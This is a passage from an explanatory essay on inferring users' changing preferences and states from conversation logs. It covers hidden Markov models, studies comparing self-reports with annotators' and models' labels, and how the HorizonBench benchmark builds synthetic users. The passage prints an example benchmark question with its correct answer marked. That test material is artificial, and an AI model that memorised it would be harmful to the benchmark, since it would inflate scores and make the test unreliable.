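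For the next reply this doesn't matter, since the value of a reply depends only on her current preference. It does matter to a developer who wants to teach an assistant which events change people's preferences. The fire, the second event and the third are equally good candidates, and only the generator's records say which it was. (In the example nothing but an event can change the preference, so knowing the date would also reveal the cause. A real person's preference might drift for no recorded reason.)

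Evidence from between the events can date the change. Suppose that, after the fire and before the second event, she wrote something that was nine times as likely to come from somebody who prefers stories. If P is certain in December, the fire's share drops to 5%, and the other two events have 47% each.

Statisticians call this kind of model a hidden Markov model. A hidden state moves from step to step with probabilities that depend only on its present value, and each observation depends only on the state at that moment. Estimating the state at one time and estimating the whole path are separate tasks, and their answers can seem to conflict. Suppose a December remark is three times as likely under P. P is then the more probable current preference, at 59%, but the most probable single trajectory, at 37%, has no change and ends in S. The three single-change trajectories have about 20% each and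 outweigh it only together. *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models* (2010) gives this as a reason to distrust the single most probable path, and *Quick Adaptive Ternary Segmentation* (2023) also warns that it can perform poorly when several paths have similar probabilities.

Choosing the most probable preference at each point separately can give a misleading history. In the same example, the probability of P is 23% after the first event, 42% after the second and 59% after the third. Picking the likelier value each time gives S, S, P, which suggests that the third event changed her mind, even though the three possible dates for a single change are equally probable. *Stochastic Analysis Seminar on Filtering Theory* (2014) explains that probabilities for the state at each time do not give the probability of a path. A sequence built this way can even include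 a step that the model rules out.

### A different assumption about the third event

So far the three events have been interchangeable, but a reader of the real conversations would know what happened in each. Suppose that the third event is of a kind that usually makes people want practical help, and that it flips this preference with probability 0.8. After two events she prefers stories with probability 74.5% and plans with probability 25.5%. After the third, the probability of P is

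0.745 × 0.8 + 0.255 × 0.2 = 0.647

P now starts at about 65%, before she has written anything in December, and the ideal reader answers with a plan. The remark about ten minutes now takes P to 79%, compared with 49% before. The new assumption also makes it clearer when the change happened. If P is certain, the trajectory that changes only at the third event has a probability of 89%, up from 33%.

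The 0.8 comes from the reader's belief about how such events affect people, since the dialogue only describes the event. Two careful readers with different beliefs could therefore reach opposite answers from the same conversation without misreading it.

### Other explanations for the same words

The calculation also assumes that her requests reflect a single preference, either S or P. Suppose that in December she writes "Just the steps, please." A lasting change from stories to plans would explain this, but so would several other things. The table gives a line she might have added in each case.

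| Explanation | A line she might have added | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| The preference depends on context | "Before a debate I need a list. Keep the stories for bad evenings." | Plans before a debate, stories otherwise |
| A passing mood | "I'm too wound up to read tonight." | Stories, from tomorrow |
| Politeness | "You've already started on a list, so let's go with that." | Stories |
| A changed belief | "My sister says stories only make nerves worse." | Whatever calms her, as before |
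| Silence about an earlier change | "I've wanted this since the fire, I just never said." | Plans, since October |
| Adaptation to the assistant | "Your stories always run to four pages." | A short story, if she could get one |

If she adds the line, the assistant has its explanation, provided she means it and knows her own reasons. People often leave such a line out, and the assistant then has to wait for more conversation.

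A passing mood is the easiest of these to detect because it ends soon. If she asks for stories again the following week and the week after, the December request probably came from a bad evening. Context takes longer to detect because the assistant has to see each context more than once. Several requests before debates and several on ordinary evenings would show the pattern, as long as she mentions which requests come before debates.

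Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, show what goes wrong with only one observation per context. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different forum, and scored them on 26 dimensions of personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk. Differences between posts by the same person made up 72 to 74% of the variance. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes behaviour as

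Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is a person's stable level, s(X) is their response to the situation X, and ε is noise. It points out that the 72 to 74% still includes the noise. With one post per person per forum, there is no way to tell a response to the forum from the mood of the day or an error in scoring. Harry and colleagues reply that pure noise would not give such similar results across 26 dimensions and two scoring methods. But the two methods hardly agreed about which posts were high or low on a given dimension (the average correlation was 0.06), though they agreed better about the overall shape of a post's profile (0.71). The low figure suggests that noise accounts for a good part of the variance.

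If a user doesn't mention a change in preference when it happens, however, later conversation can't show when it happened. A user whose preference changed in October but who first mentioned it in December writes the same messages from then on as a user whose preference changed in December. Li and colleagues' generator stores both the date of a change and the date when the user expresses it, so its records distinguish the two users. An ordinary log contains only the second date.

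### What hidden Markov models add

A longer history can supply some of the numbers assumed in the worked example. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, proved that the distribution of three consecutive observations determines how often the hidden state changes and how likely each observation is in each state. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) had already shown that, with finitely many kinds of observation and r hidden states, the distribution of 2r − 1 consecutive observations is enough for nearly all parameter values, which also means three observations when there are two states.

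Three observations are enough because, given the state at the middle one, whatever comes before is independent of whatever comes after. The three therefore act as separate readings of one hidden state, and their correlations provide information that a single reading can't.

Gassiat and colleagues assume four conditions. The number of states must be known, and the chain must be stationary, which means the share of users in each state stays the same over time. The table of transition probabilities must have full rank. With the two preferences of the example, this fails only if an event flips the preference exactly half the time, because the old preference then doesn't help predict the new one. Finally, the distributions of observations in the states must be linearly independent. With two states, this means that people who prefer stories and people who prefer plans must not write in exactly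 the same way.

Politeness can break the last condition. The contented user and the polite one from the first section would be two hidden states that produce the same messages, so a longer history separates them only if the polite user is sometimes less polite. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) notes that adding dummy states to a hidden Markov model gives a different model with the same outputs, and calls this construction trivial. Telling the two users apart wouldn't improve predictions of the next message, but it would help in choosing a reply that suits the user.

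The theorem also does not determine which state is S and which is P, because swapping the labels throughout the model does not change how well it fits the observations. A reader settles this by assuming that people who ask for stories usually like them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this sort of outside assumption is unavoidable.

Even when every condition holds, the theorem is about rates across many runs of conversation, and one user's three messages are a single draw from the distribution it requires. Knowing the rates doesn't reveal one person's path either. The worked example assumed the flip rate and the likelihood ratios from the start, and eight trajectories were still possible.

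A changed belief is hard to separate from a changed preference because, as the previous section explained, different combinations of belief and desire produce the same request. A longer history helps if it includes something that tests the belief. If a friend reads her a story that calms her, and she then goes back to asking for stories, her sister's advice probably led to the December request.

### Habit, character and adaptation

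Adaptation to the assistant raises a problem familiar from labor economics. People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed later. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations. Unemployment may change a person's preferences or prospects, so that an otherwise identical person who had kept their job would behave differently afterwards, which he calls true state dependence. Or people may differ from the outset in ways that nobody measured, and past unemployment only reflects those differences.

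He illustrates the explanations with urns of red and black balls. Here, drawing a red ball stands for asking for steps. If each user has their own urn and its contents never change, past requests predict future ones because they reveal what is in the urn. If all users start with the same urn and more red balls are added each time a red one is drawn, asking for steps makes the next such request more likely. A third scheme replaces a random handful of balls after every draw, whatever colour was drawn, so past requests predict later ones less well as time passes. This scheme is a hidden Markov model and is the closest to the worked example, where life events change the preference regardless of what the user has asked for.

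Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a snapshot of many people, so they need to follow individuals over time. A user's chance of asking for steps stays the same throughout the history if the urns are fixed, but changes with experience if requests reinforce themselves. Pooling many users' histories can make it look as though asking for steps creates the habit, when some users have always wanted steps. The simplest version of Heckman's model addresses this by giving each person their own baseline. He found that past work affected whether married women aged 45 to 59 were working, but that estimates which handled the differences between women badly greatly exaggerated the effect.

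Longer histories have limits here too. If each user has a fixed tendency, circumstances don't change and each choice is independent of the earlier ones, the order of the choices carries no information, so two requests for stories followed by two for plans are as likely as the same four requests alternating. If a history has more long runs than this account predicts, the account is wrong. According to *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026), the runs don't show why, because reinforcement, moods that last for several choices and real changes in preference all produce them. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025), however, finds that with a long enough record, researchers can estimate both the lasting differences between people and the effects of their past choices, provided that people choose according to the statistical model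 it assumes.

The same difficulty appears in real chat logs. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how 7,955 people opened their conversations with a chatbot. Among regular users, those who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for the rest. Early use may have formed a habit, or these users may already have been polite. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by including a baseline for each user in their regression, and the effect of early use remained very large. However, their model assumes that the baselines are unrelated to early use, when a naturally polite person would have a high baseline and also say "please" early. Zhu and colleagues accept that their data cannot support causal claims.

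Changes over time in a whole population are even weaker evidence that individuals have adapted. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts had fewer polite phrases and more often left the requested action unstated, which they take as a sign that users had learned how much the system could infer. But the two sets of prompts may have come from different people. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through part of 2024 and found that individuals changed little. The population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because new users arrived with different habits. New users could also explain the change in ChatGPT prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson add that their averages would miss individual changes in different directions.

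People react to an assistant's responses both within a conversation and from one to the next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) notes that a response can lead a user to change the task, its difficulty or the way they phrase the request. As long as the assistant stays the same, a user who has learned to avoid its long stories looks like a user who has lost interest in stories. Changing the assistant can distinguish the two. Zhu and colleagues looked at 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing had settled by the end of their time with GPT-3.5 and became more varied again when they started using GPT-4. These people chose when to switch, so a new kind of task might have prompted both the switch and the new phrasing. For the December user, the useful change would be to an assistant that tells shorter stories. If she starts asking for stories again, their length had probably put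 her off.

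## Studies comparing outsiders' readings with people's own reports

A first-person label is a user's own report of what she felt or intended, such as her answer when asked why she wanted steps instead of a story. A third-party label is inferred from her words alone, usually by a hired annotator or a language model. Most datasets of emotions and intentions in text rely on third-party labels, which are cheap and which researchers can add to old logs. A few studies have collected both kinds and measured how much they differ.

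### Thoughts that users noted as they chatted

For *ThoughtTrace*, published in May 2026, Jin and colleagues recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each person chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes to work on each with a chatbot. Participants could add private notes to any message, which the chatbot never received, to explain why they sent their own messages or how they reacted to the chatbot's replies. They wrote 10,174 notes in 2,155 conversations with 20 models. The sample leans towards people aged 18 to 34 and people with degrees, as frequent users of AI do.

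In one conversation, a user asks how to prepare for a trip. According to the private note, they are anxious and have little experience of travelling abroad. The chatbot sends a standard checklist, which the user finds generic because it ignores the conference they are going to. In their next message, they ask for a structured breakdown without complaining about the checklist.

Jin and colleagues asked three leading models of the time (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to infer the notes from the conversations. When guessing a reaction, the models also saw the user's next message if there was one. A different model then scored how well each guess matched the note, from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means a vague or incidental connection, and 3 means the guess captures part of the note but misses its core. The average score was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions.

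It is hard to know how bad that result is. The test involved only models, so it doesn't show whether a friend or a trained annotator would do better. The guesses were also limited to one sentence, and a user with three reasons for sending a message may have written down only one, so a true guess could still score 2.

The messages left out much of what people were thinking. A model rated how fully each message conveyed the thought behind it, on a similar five-point scale. The average was 3.22 for reasons and 2.00 for reactions. People seem to tell a chatbot what they want more readily than what they thought of its last reply. Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the private notes and 450 in the messages from the same conversations, so a reader who relied on open complaints would miss more than half of the cases in the notes.

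The notes also helped the same three models predict each user's next message. Adding the notes to the conversation raised the models' average score for similarity to the real message from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. Opus gained the most, from 21.3 to 35.5, while the other two gained 6 or 7 points. Even with the notes, the predictions were poor, since 25 on this scale means minimal overlap and 50 means a partial match.

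The gain may be larger than ordinary notes would produce. Jin and colleagues used only notes that a model had rated at least 4 out of 5 for quality. Participants could also write notes at any time, even after the ten minutes were up, so some reactions may have been written after the message they helped to predict. Some reactions also almost state the next message, such as one in which the user likes the reply but wants specific hotels within their budget.

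### Emotions in people's own posts

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested both human readers and models on social media posts. 123 people in the United States submitted 729 posts they had written in the past year. For each post, the writer ticked every emotion it expressed from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral".

Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race (the in-group), and three differed from the writer on at least two of these (the out-group). Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task. The table compares each group's majority label with the writers' own labels, averaged over the 28 categories.

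| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group annotators | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Out-group annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Precision is the share of the outsiders' labels that the writer had also chosen, and recall is the share of the writer's labels that the outsiders found. F1 combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score. The models scored highest because they found more of the writers' emotions, but the writers hadn't chosen most of the labels the models applied. Some errors confused similar emotions, such as labeling excitement as joy. Merging the emotions into seven broad categories removes many of these errors, but F1 rose only to 0.54 for the models and to 0.47 and 0.45 for the two groups of people.

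Annotators who shared a background with the writer did slightly better individually, with an average F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for those who didn't. Telling the models the writer's age group, gender and race made a statistically detectable difference, but it hardly mattered in practice.

Outsiders did well when a post named the feeling, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly with posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its writer had labelled as love, excitement and optimism. Some writers labelled their own posts "neutral" even though the posts sounded emotional.

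The writers' labels have weaknesses too. Some posts were months old, and a writer who has forgotten the moment has to interpret the post much as a stranger would. The survey also asked what the post expressed, which may not be what the writer felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues judged that 9.2% of the writers' labels had no reasonable basis in the posts. They kept these labels in the analysis because nobody else can verify what a writer felt. If some of these labels were careless clicks, the outsiders' true accuracy is a little higher than the table shows.

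### Taking a perspective and asking for one

Psychologists have compared people's guesses with first-person reports since about 1990, mostly using video. William Ickes studied what he called empathic accuracy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* describes as the ability to infer the specific content of someone's thoughts and feelings. In the standard method, as Hall describes it, two people talk on camera and then watch the recording separately. Each reports the thoughts and feelings they had during the conversation. Perceivers then try to infer what the other person reported and are scored on how close they come.

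*ThoughtTrace* resembles Ickes's method, except that its participants could write notes during the conversation. Ickes's method does not interrupt the conversation, but it relies more on memory.

*Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* cites a 1992 study by Stinson and Ickes as an example of people drawing on what they already know. Male friends in the study inferred each other's thoughts more accurately than strangers did, and neither similar dispositions nor a more involved conversation explained the advantage. An assistant with months of history with a user may have some of this knowledge, but an annotator reading a stranger's log has none.

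Readers of a chat log also can't hear the user's voice or see their face. According to Hall, Archer and Akert gave some people only a typed transcript in an earlier experiment, and concluded that the words did not contribute to accuracy on their test of social judgment. This finding probably doesn't fully apply to chat, because people who type to an assistant know that it has only their words.

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments testing the common advice to imagine yourself in the other person's place. Participants tried to judge emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies or predict their spouse's preferences. Only some were told to take the other person's perspective. In a separate survey of 336 people, about 68% predicted that this instruction would improve accuracy.

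The experiments found no consistent improvement. If anything, accuracy fell overall, while confidence sometimes rose. The instruction made people rely less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no more accurate. Eyal and colleagues point out that one's own view is often a good guide. Married couples tend to have similar tastes, and in a 1987 experiment spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming their spouse shared their own.

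In the final experiment, learning the other person's view through conversation improved accuracy, but imagining it did not. Asking has an obvious advantage when the correct answer is whatever the person reports. For readers of logs, the more useful finding is that extra effort with the same evidence did not make up for missing evidence. Epley and Eyal (2019), in *Through a Looking Glass, Darkly*, also recommend asking, and add that people seem largely unable to tell when their way of reading another mind is working, so an annotator's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

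### States that models add to old logs

Most conversation logs don't include reports from the users, so researchers who want to train a model on users' states often have another model fill in those states afterwards.

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used customer-service chats from a mobile app to train a simulated customer whose interest rises and falls as a real customer's does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each conversation and gave every customer message a likely reason and an intent score from 0 to 5. Anyone can check the scores at the ends of the scale, because a 0 is an empty reply from a customer who has dropped out and a 5 requires the customer to have given contact details. Scores from 2 to 4 stand for growing engagement and take more interpretation.

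Claude had the whole conversation, including its ending, when it scored each message. It may therefore have overestimated the early interest of customers who eventually left a phone number. If so, the labels would make interest look steadier than it was, which matters for a simulator meant to learn how interest changes.

Three trained annotators checked Claude's work by labelling 300 conversations without seeing its answers. Chen and colleagues report agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.77 among the annotators and 0.71 between Claude and their majority label. The check mainly covered the customers' personality traits and initial aims rather than the score for each message. Claude's rationales scored at least 4 out of 5 for plausibility in 92% of cases. But a plausible rationale can still be wrong, since a customer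 who asks about a price may want to buy or may be comparing shops. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the rationale as the customer's actual state of mind.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to add 238,636 user states to WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Each state includes a thought in the user's voice about the assistant's last reply, a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5, and a reaction. Gemini classed 14% of the reactions as critical, 1% as praise and the rest as neutral. In *ThoughtTrace*, 72% of the private reactions were clearly positive. The studies define reactions differently, and *ThoughtTrace* asked people directly whether they were satisfied, but the contrast suggests that satisfied users often don't say so.

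Naous and colleagues trained simulated users on most of these states and tested them against the rest, which they treated as ground truth. They also ran a better test on 909 conversations in which real users had rated the assistant. The trained simulators' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the users' own, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Models that were only instructed to play a user scored 0.24 to 0.34. Training on the logs and Gemini's labels therefore seems to have helped the simulators predict satisfaction, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the users' rankings. The test can't show how much of the shortfall comes from Gemini's labels and how much from the smaller models trained on them.

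Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, could compare labels made from a transcript with labels made from a fuller record. They used recordings of a search game in which one player looks for boxes in a set of rooms while another, who has an incomplete map, gives directions over an audio link. Two annotators read the transcripts of six games, which contained 1,142 utterances. After each utterance, they recorded what each player believed, wanted and had agreed to do. They then discussed their disagreements until none were left. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz repeated the procedure with video from the searcher's head camera.

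A language model compared the two sets of labels and flagged 1,578 discrepancies. That number is much too high, since Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the 187 flagged in the first game and found only 98 correct. But 98 real discrepancies in a game of 173 utterances is still a lot for labels on which the annotators agreed completely. Some were unavoidable, because the searcher sees and does things that neither player mentions.

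The labels made with video are still an outsider's reading. The head camera can show that the searcher is in room 3, but a searcher who has lost count of the rooms may believe it is room 2.

### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose that 100 users write "thanks, that helps". Of these, 60 are pleased and 40 are just being polite, but every annotator marks all 100 as pleased. The annotators agree perfectly and are right 60% of the time. If only 30 of the users were pleased, the annotators would still agree perfectly but be right 30% of the time. Their agreement shows that they interpret the words the same way, and they would do so regardless of how the users felt.

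Two annotators can agree on every question and be wrong every time, so high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Disagreement is more informative because it limits how accurate they can be. When a question has one right answer, two annotators who give different answers can't both be right. If they agree on 60% of the questions, their average accuracy can be at most 80%, which requires both to be right whenever they agree and one to be right whenever they disagree.

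Agreement would be good evidence if annotators made their mistakes independently. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, they are right 93% of the time when all three agree. But annotators of a log read the same words and share conventions about what they usually mean, so a polite "thanks" is likely to mislead all three.

Language models can share errors too. The five models that Li, Zhou and colleagues tested were unanimous on 84% of their decisions about whether a post expressed a given emotion. Much of that agreement was easy, since most of the 28 categories plainly don't apply to a given post. But the models shared an error on the neutral category. The writers called 6.3% of their posts neutral (about 46 posts), while the models' majority vote called only one post neutral (0.1%). Adding more models with the same tendency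 would not have corrected this.

The choice of answer key affects how capable models appear. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer speakers' beliefs, desires, emotions and trust from counselling and persuasion dialogues. GPT-4o wrote the multiple-choice options, and human verifiers confirmed which option was correct, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 to 0.92. Most of the 14 models tested scored at least 80%. In *ThoughtTrace*, where the answer key was the user's own report, the average guess missed the core of that report.

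Multiple choice is easier than free text, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In *DialToM*, outsiders endorsed the correct answer, and nobody asked the speakers. Yadav and colleagues kept only about 83% of these questions after combining the verifiers' judgments. Dropping questions on which people disagree makes a test cleaner, but it probably also removes many of the dialogues that fit more than one state of mind.

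Third-party labels are the right choice when the goal is to measure the reader's impression, for example when a company wants to know whether its assistant's replies come across as rude. They can also show that a model's interpretation of a conversation is similar to people's, and Chen and colleagues' kappa of 0.71 supports this.

### Objections to self-report

Asking people about their thoughts can change those thoughts. Jin and colleagues accept that participants who know they will have to explain themselves may adopt clearer intentions or stronger opinions, because those are easier to put into words. They therefore describe their data as reported thoughts rather than thoughts as they occurred.

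Some of their instructions may have made this worse. The researchers said in the tutorial that they would evaluate the quality of participants' notes, and in the box for reactions they asked where and why participants were satisfied or dissatisfied. This gave users with no particular opinion of a reply a reason to form one. Comparing these conversations with those of people who weren't taking notes would show whether taking notes changed what users wrote, but not whether it changed what they thought.

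People also have limited access to the causes of their behaviour. *ThoughtTrace* records only what participants could notice and express. If a user writes that she asked for a shorter answer because she was busy, when the last answer had actually bored her, a model that correctly infers her boredom would score lower for it.

Another objection, based on Slovic's work on preferences formed on the spot, is that a user may have had no preference until somebody asked. The December user from HorizonBench, for example, may never have compared stories with action plans. She might sincerely choose plans if a researcher asks the night before a debate, when she is thinking about how little time she has, and just as sincerely choose stories on a quiet Sunday, when she is thinking about what she enjoys.

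Asking a user about her preference may create the one she reports, which is a different problem from a false or incomplete report. If she had no preference before the question, an outsider couldn't have found one in her earlier messages. Marking an annotator wrong because the user answered "plans" would treat an effect of the question as a fact about the earlier conversation.

Researchers can look for constructed preferences by asking again later or in different words. If the answer changes over time, though, the person may have had a preference and changed it. *ThoughtTrace* can't distinguish a constructed preference from one that changed, because its notes record reactions to particular messages and the study did not ask people the same questions again later. A later section covers a 13-week survey that tracked people's preferences for longer.

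### What self-reports can still settle

Even an imperfect self-report can distinguish people whose messages look the same, such as the contented user and the polite one from the first section. The polite user has less reason to pretend in a note the assistant never receives, although she may still want to please the researchers.

Users' reports are most trustworthy about plain matters, such as what the task is for, when it is due or how much they can spend. People can be wrong about their own motives, but they are rarely wrong about facts such as having a conference to attend. Many of the notes in *ThoughtTrace* concern plain matters. About 37% of the reasons describe the user's goal or motivation, and another 13% give background or constraints.

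Imperfect reports can also help compare readers, as long as the reports' errors are random. But if taking notes makes people give tidier reasons than they really had, the comparison will favour a model that tends to guess tidy reasons.

The gain in predicting users' next messages in *ThoughtTrace* gives some support to Manski's advice to ask people directly. A more direct test would give one model the user's own note and another an outsider's guess at it, then compare their predictions. If the guess helped just as much, the benefit might come from having any written interpretation of the conversation.

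Jin and colleagues also tested whether users' private reactions help in training. They had a model rewrite replies that users disliked, guided by either the users' private reactions or their next messages. They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to prefer the rewrites. On Arena-Hard, a general test of following instructions, its win rate rose from 24.6% to 47.9% with the private reactions and to 44.0% with the messages. The private reactions also identified more than twice as many disliked replies as the messages did, so some of the difference may come from having more examples. Arena-Hard doesn't measure whether these users would have been happier.

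Each task lasted at most ten minutes, so the notes can't show how a preference changes over months. To study that with first-person labels, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly over months, and the questioning might affect their preferences.

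## How conversations are generated from a known user state

Researchers who invent a user have no real person to question, and they can make the user's history as long as they like. The practice of choosing the answer before writing the text is older than large language models.

### Earlier tests that began with the labels

In 2015, Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook released bAbI, a set of twenty question-answering tasks. Their program simulated a tiny world in which characters walked between rooms and picked things up, and it printed each action as a short sentence. If John picked up the milk and walked to the garden, the program recorded that the milk was in the garden, so nobody had to label the answer by hand. A reader could also work out the answer, because the text included every action that mattered.

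Builders of dialogue systems simulated customers in a similar way. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) describes the agenda-based simulator, which starts from a goal, creates an agenda of things to say and updates it during the conversation. Its behaviour is easy to inspect, but someone who knows the task has to specify which moves can follow which.

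In 2018, Pararth Shah and colleagues at Google published a method called dialogue self-play, in which a simulated customer and booking system exchanged bare actions, such as requesting a time or confirming a film. A program turned these into stilted sentences, and crowd workers reworded them. Abhinav Rastogi and colleagues, also at Google, used the same approach for the 2019 Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which has more than 16,000 dialogues about services such as flights and restaurants. The workers had to repeat names and times exactly so that a program could still find them.

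Language models now do the rewording and most of the planning. The hidden user state has also changed. It used to be a goal, such as booking a table at seven, which the user eventually had to state for the booking to succeed. Now it can be a preference the user has developed, such as for action plans, which they may not mention in months of chatting.

### The record behind the September user

The user in the HorizonBench example is Mei Ling Chen, who runs a traditional Asian restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. Her six months of conversations total about 370,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 163,000 for an average user. If a language model wrote each conversation without a lasting record of her, her character would drift. Li and colleagues therefore store her state outside the model, in what they call a mental state graph, and supply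 it each time the model writes.

The graph contains her profile, the people she knows, the events of her life and her preferences. A preference covers a whole area, such as emotional support, and has several attributes, each of which is one of the K dimensions from the first section. The attributes for emotional support include a reply's structure and tone. Edges connect preferences that depend on one another. For example, a diet affects the choice of restaurants, which affects plans for going out with friends.

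The assistant has a state too, a_t, which includes the preferences she has told it about so far.

### From an occasion to a changed preference

The generator starts by choosing an occasion for a conversation:

e_t ~ p(e | u_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, e_{1:t−1}; β)

The choice of event depends on both states and on all earlier events, so the same thing doesn't keep happening to the user. The weights β set how common each kind of occasion is. Li and colleagues took them from data on how people use AI companions (26% emotional support, 26% storytelling together and 22% romantic interactions). HorizonBench's users therefore resemble companion app users more than people who use an assistant at work.

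A break-up prompts Mei Ling's conversation on 26 September. She asks the assistant to listen rather than lecture. It compares her recovery to artisans restoring a temple mural, and she likes the comparison. The records now list storytelling as her preferred structure and "serene and reflective" as her preferred tone.

Some occasions are life events, which can change what she prefers:

u_t = f_evo(u_{t−1}, e_t^life, G; φ_evo)

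Here G is the graph and φ_evo stands for the settings, including the 15% chance of a change used in the worked example. The two to five preferences that change together are linked in the graph, since a new job can affect somebody's commute, working habits and spending.

In the instructions that Li and colleagues publish for this step, the generator gives a language model the user's profile and the preferences that are about to change. The model then has to invent one event that could plausibly change all of those preferences, choose clearly different new values and write a reason for each. The generator therefore starts with the preferences to change, although the formula reads as though the event comes first.

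Three events changed how Mei Ling likes to be supported. After a fire at the restaurant in October, she preferred a joyful tone and wanted action steps early in a reply. After a national heritage award in November, she preferred a steady, confident tone and also wanted affirmations. When she announced her run for City Council, also in November, her preferred structure changed from stories to step-by-step action plans. From the conversation in the worked example alone, any of the three events could have explained this last change, but the records suggest it was the council campaign.

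After a user's preference changes, the generator writes a short conversation in which she mentions the event but not her new preference. She may express the new preference later. Li and colleagues examined 200 questions about changed preferences and found that the conversation about the event was the only evidence of the change for 109. For the other 91, the history also contained a later conversation in which the user expressed the new preference.

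### Outline first, then turns

A language model plans each conversation before writing it. The outline sets which preferences come up, in what order and how plainly. The model then writes the user's and the assistant's messages in turn:

m^u_{t,k} ~ p_u(m | u_t, e_t, H_{t,k−1})

m^a_{t,k} ~ p_a(m | a_t, m^u_{t,k}, H_{t,k−1})

The index k counts the turns within conversation t, and H_{t,k−1} is what the user and assistant have written in it so far. The user's messages depend on her real state u_t, but the assistant's depend only on a_t, so the assistant may use a preference only if she has already expressed it. Without this rule, the assistant might start sending Mei Ling action plans in November, and its replies would reveal that her preference had changed before she said so.

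Li and colleagues make two more versions of some conversations, rewriting only the messages in which the user expresses a preference and the assistant's next reply. The user states the preference directly in the explicit version and reveals it only through side remarks and context in the implicit one. Because the events, preferences and questions stay the same, researchers can attribute a difference in a model's average score between the versions to the wording, which they couldn't do with ordinary logs.

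In its subtlest writing mode, the generator can use only passing remarks, anecdotes about other people and similar hints. It is instructed to write a conversation in which at most one or two readers in ten would notice the preference. Most people would miss such a hint, so a model's failure to notice it is weak evidence about how the model compares with a careful human reader.

### Two dates for every preference

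The graph stores the date when the user last expressed a preference separately from the date of any change to it. Once the user has not expressed the preference for 30 days, the generator can choose it for a question, and it becomes more likely to do so as more time passes. A change does not restart the 30 days, so the generator does not have to wait a month after every change before testing it.

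Suppose that Mei Ling last mentioned the structure of replies on 26 September. By 4 December she has not mentioned it for 69 days, though her preference changed only in November. The generator selects this preference and creates a situation in which it would matter. Mei Ling has a live radio debate the next day about an emergency rezoning vote, developers have called her block blighted, and she asks the assistant for a game plan. After some preparation she is still shaky and asks for the confidence jolt.

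### The five-option question

At this point the generator stops the conversation and offers five possible replies. When the preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies always expresses the old value.

| Recorded structure | What Mei Ling would receive |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step action plan (correct) | Three lines to write on a card and rehearse twice |
| Storytelling (outdated option) | A scene at dawn in which a lone advocate walks to City Hall |
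| Reflective questions | Questions about why Boston's community valued its heritage |
| Rapid-fire tips | Shoulders back, slow the first sentence, keep water nearby |
| Free-flowing empathy | An invitation to stop and breathe for a second |

All five options would suit a nervous candidate, so a model should need her history to choose between them. To enforce this, Li and colleagues tested each question on five language models that could see the current conversation and some earlier ones, but not the full history. They kept only the questions that all five models got wrong. This left 4,245 of the 45,006 questions, 2,484 about changed preferences and 1,761 about unchanged ones.

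If the five models had guessed independently, about a third of the questions would have passed the filter (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). Only 9% did, so the visible conversation must often have pointed to the recorded answer. Removing those questions makes the test depend more on the history. But the filter also keeps questions that all five models fail because the recorded answer is a bad one.

Li and colleagues ran the whole process with three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash), and each produced 120 users. A quirk in how one model writes stories or plans should therefore affect only part of the benchmark.

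### What other designs fix in advance

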